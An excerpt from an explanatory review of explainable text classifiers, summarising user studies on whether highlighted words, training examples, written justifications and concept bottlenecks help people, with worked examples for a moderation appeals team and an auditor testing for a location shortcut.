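In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to judge whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake, using a set of 320 reviews. People working alone do about as well as chance at this task, while a simple linear classifier was right 87 percent of the time. Some workers saw the words to which the classifier gave the most weight, and others saw the two most similar training reviews, one genuine and one fake. Without the classifier's label, these explanations helped only slightly. Showing the label alone improved accuracy by about 21 percent in relative terms.

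Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the data. They estimated that accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with highlighted words, 8 with similar reviews and 7 with randomly highlighted words, with overlapping margins of error. Random highlights cannot help anyone recognise a fake review. They may have made the classifier seem more authoritative, so that people followed it more often, which improved their accuracy because the classifier was much better than people at this task. Lai and Tan's results fit this reading, since adding explanations to the label had about the same effect as telling workers that the classifier was accurate.

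Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on how much such explanations can contribute. A program computes the explanation from the text and the prediction, so an ideal reader of both would learn nothing new from it. The explanation can only help people use information they already have. On the fake hotel reviews, people without explanations achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing. On the sentiment of product reviews, explanations added almost nothing beyond what people's own decisions already reflected.

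*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) had about 100 people per condition judge the sentiment of 50 beer or book reviews, with help from a classifier that was right 84 percent of the time. On beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone, 89 percent when they saw the classifier's label and confidence, and 88 percent when the words supporting the label were also highlighted. Another task used 20 questions from a law-school admission test and gave people short written justifications for the recommended answer. These did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence either, although one of the researchers wrote them and they were at least as fluent as a model's would have been at the time.

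On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, highlighted words raised accuracy by 5 percent when the classifier was wrong, perhaps because most people could recognise its mistakes unaided. The researchers also tried showing evidence for both labels when the classifier was unsure. People agreed with it less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

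Similar training examples carry the same risk. In another test of ProtoTEx, Das and colleagues asked workers to judge whether sentences contained propaganda. Workers without help were right 59 percent of the time. Those who saw the model's prediction and five training examples were right 84 percent of the time when the model was right, but only 26 percent when it was wrong, even though they had been warned that half of the predictions were wrong. Showing the examples without the prediction also lowered accuracy when the model was wrong, to 38 percent.

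*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, with 705 people. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, with the help of six concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The other group used features such as a striped chest to distinguish two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, two of which the classifier got wrong.

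| Help from the classifier | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the gain came from the label, and the differences between the three kinds of help could be due to chance. On emails that the classifier got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the label. This difference only just reached statistical significance, but it is the best evidence from these studies that an explanation can make people less likely to accept a mistake.

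Changing the concepts helped with birds but not with emails. People were right on 88 percent of the birds for which they changed a concept and 79 percent of the others. For emails, the figures were 82 and 83 percent. Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when the task is difficult but the concepts are easy to see. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding these people raised accuracy on birds to 86 percent, significantly above the 79 percent for people shown only the label. But this compares the more active members of one group with everyone in the other, so the difference may partly reflect effort.

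Across many kinds of task, explanations help only a little on average. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions.

### What people like

People usually prefer written reasons to highlighted words. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 people two explanations for each of six product reviews that a classifier had judged real or fake. One highlighted words, and the other was a short list of reasons written by a language model, such as that the reviewer had described the same item as a gift for a daughter and for a son. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the written reasons, average ratings ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction, with trust at 1.22.

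The study did not measure whether people identified more fake reviews or whether the reasons were faithful. Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about what makes a review look fake and built the answers into the prompt. The prompt also told the language model to classify the review itself, so its reasons might not describe the classifier behind the highlighted words. A second prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". The result is therefore strong evidence that the reasons are plausible, but the higher trust could be a problem if they are wrong.

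Hase and Bansal also asked students how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. They found no evidence that students who rated an explanation more highly were better at predicting the model's output. A team that chooses the explanation users prefer may therefore get one that helps users no more than the others.

### Different explanations of the same texts

Some studies compare explanations without testing people. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compared the words that four language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters listed as the basis for their correct labels, the words that people marked as important, and the scores that post-hoc methods gave every word. Agreement between models and people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was mostly 0.4 to 0.6 on English film-review sentences,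 0.12 to 0.48 on news articles about forced labour, and 0.12 to 0.24 on evidence about climate claims. Agreement among the people who marked the climate evidence was only 0.36, so a model could hardly have agreed with them much more.

Brandl and Eberle then masked the words and measured how far the model's preference for the correct label fell. The words the models listed had at least as much effect as those people marked, and the first few listed words had more effect than the first few from the post-hoc methods. But the test favoured the listed words, because Brandl and Eberle masked them in the order that did the most damage and masked the post-hoc words in order of score. In random order, the listed words had a weaker effect. The post-hoc methods also gave high scores to markers such as the one that opens the prompt, which affect the computation but mean nothing to a reader.

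*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, published in October 2026, compares two kinds of explanation based on 18 signs of a drug overdose that experts had listed. One quotes the sentences that mention these signs, and the other uses a fixed statement for each sign, such as "There is injection equipment reported on-scene." The table shows macro-F1 on 927 reports for two language models with 8 billion parameters each.

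| What the label depends on | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 81.1% | 76.6% |
| Extracted sentences only | 77.8% | 76.5% |
| Full report and extracted sentences | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| Full report and standard statements | 81.2% | 77.6% |
| Full report, with one model writing statements and label | 77.9% | 76.8% |

Extracted sentences helped more than standard statements when the predictor also had the full report. Predicting from the extracted sentences alone, the only version with a guarantee, lowered the score by 3.3 points for Llama and by almost nothing for Qwen.

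The researchers also predicted the label from yes-or-no answers for the 18 signs, a simple concept bottleneck. This method scored only 62.1 percent. Some of the loss may come from poor detection, because the program's F1 at finding sentences about the signs was just 60 percent before experts' corrections. The rest suggests that yes-or-no answers omit details that matter. In one report, "drug use" meant only marijuana, which the experts had excluded because of its low risk. The quoted sentence made this clear, but a "yes" for drug use would not have. The reports all came from one jurisdiction, and the study did not test free-form justifications.

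### The kinds side by side

The table lists the design guarantees and the main risks and drawbacks. Its accuracy figures come from different tasks and encoders, so they show roughly how much accuracy a developer might lose but cannot be used to rank the kinds. The figures are mainly from Jain and colleagues for selected words, Das and colleagues and Hong and colleagues for prototypes, Wiegreffe and colleagues for written justifications, and Ludan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues for concepts.

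| | Selected words | Training examples | Written justification | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guaranteed by design** | Dropped words never reach the predictor | The label follows from distances to examples or prototypes | Nothing, unless the label model receives only the justification or scores one for each label | The label follows from the concept scores |
| **Main way of failing** | The selector decides first and passes on words that agree | Nobody can tell which similarity mattered | A convincing reason played no part in the decision | The list omits something, or a score carries more than its name says |
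| **Best available test** | Edit the unselected words and run both parts again | Edit one shared feature and measure the distance again | Check whether it helps an observer predict the answer to a changed text | Have two people apply the definitions, and look for concepts that restate the label |
| **Accuracy cost** | 0 to 9 points | 0 to 2 points with a similar encoder | 0 to 6 points if the label comes first, 2 to 16 if it depends on the justification alone; prompted models may gain | Under 1 point to about 8, and up to 20 on unsuitable tasks |
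| **Running cost** | Usually two encoder passes | One encoder pass and a search | Generating the text, often at 10 or more times the tokens of a bare label | One encoder pass, or a language-model call for each concept |
| **Data needed** | Labels | Labels, and training texts that users may see | Labels and human justifications, or none with a prompted model | Labels, and concept scores from people or a language model |

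### A moderation team that must answer appeals

Suppose a platform's classifier removes the post "He called us vermin and the council did nothing" as hateful. The author appeals, and the team has to say why the classifier removed it and whether the decision should stand.

If a classifier removes a post, a rationale such as "called us vermin" shows the post's author which words the predictor received, but not which rule the post broke. A written justification generated after the label could name the rule, but it may not be the reason for the removal. Using training examples would mean showing the author other people's removed posts.

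A concept bottleneck fits this task better if its concepts come from the platform's own rules. Suppose, with invented weights, that the classifier computes

score = −1.0 + 2.5 × (compares people to animals) − 2.0 × (reports abuse by someone else)

and converts the score to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). It has marked the first concept as present and missed the second, so the score is 1.5 and the probability of "hateful" is 82 percent. The author points out that the post reports an insult. A reviewer agrees and changes the second concept to 1. The score falls to −0.5 and the probability to 38 percent, so the team restores the post. It can tell the author exactly which judgement was wrong.

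Whether this works depends on the concepts. Rules about hateful speech are probably more like the email concepts in Bogani and colleagues' study than a bird's striped chest, and correcting the email concepts did not improve accuracy. Two moderators should first score a few hundred posts separately, and the team should then rewrite or drop the concepts they disagree on. If too few concepts remain, a rationale classifier with an exact mask is the better choice, as long as the reviewer also edits the unselected words and reruns the classifier.

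The team also has to decide where to use the concept bottleneck. Suppose there are 100,000 posts a day, and the concept bottleneck is two percentage points less accurate than an ordinary classifier. Using it for every post would cause 2,000 extra mistakes a day. If only 500 people appeal, even perfect answers to all of them would not make up for those mistakes. The team could instead use the ordinary classifier for the first decision and the concept bottleneck for appeals. It would have to present the appeal as a new decision, because the concept scores do not explain the original removal.

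Reviewers may accept a wrong label because it comes with a good reason, as people did with the beer reviews. They should therefore record their own decision before they see the classifier's. None of these studies tested an appeals process, so this advice is an inference from other tasks. The platform and its users have to decide how many extra mistakes to accept in exchange for a better answer.

### An auditor looking for a shortcut

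An auditor usually cannot change the classifier. Suppose a company uses one to sort 200,000 customer complaints into urgent and routine, and staff at its Leeds branch used to mark almost everything urgent. The classifier may have learned from their labels to treat the word "Leeds" as a sign of urgency.

If the classifier selects words, the auditor can count how often it keeps each word when that word appears. A high rate for "Leeds" would stand out, even if nobody had suspected it. This is the main advantage of selected words for an audit, since in a concept bottleneck the branch's effect could be hidden in a score such as "severity of the problem". The auditor could read all 20 prototypes in an hour, but a cluster of complaints from Leeds might also all be about refunds. Written justifications are the least promising, because a model trained on human reasons is unlikely to cite the branch.

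A low rate for "Leeds" would not prove that the classifier ignores the branch, for the same reason as in the "Iran" example. The auditor can look for a hidden influence by comparing complaints with the same selected words. If 80 percent of the "refund" complaints that mention Leeds are classified as urgent, but only 30 percent of the others are, the branch may be affecting the selection. Complaints from Leeds could also be more serious, so the auditor still has to edit the texts to test whether the branch matters.

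Suppose the auditor takes 400 complaints that mention Leeds, replaces the name with Bristol, and finds that 40 labels change. Replacing a weekday in another 400 complaints changes 8 labels. The rates are 10 and 2 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 5 to 11 percentage points. The branch name therefore affects some labels, regardless of what the explanations contain.

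There is little direct evidence on how well auditors use explanations. Guo and colleagues simulated an audit to determine whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations listed the internal features that a post-hoc method had identified as mattering most to a prediction. Three features contained almost all the information needed, but a language model playing the auditor became only 2 percentage points more accurate when given three features and 4 points when given five. The study did not test human auditors or any built-in explanations. Schlegel and colleagues point out that every new method needs its own costly tests with people.

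The auditor must also decide when to stop looking for shortcuts, because edits can confirm a suspected shortcut but can never rule out others. That decision depends on how much harm a missed shortcut could do, which is much greater for complaints about faulty gas boilers than for complaints about late parcels.
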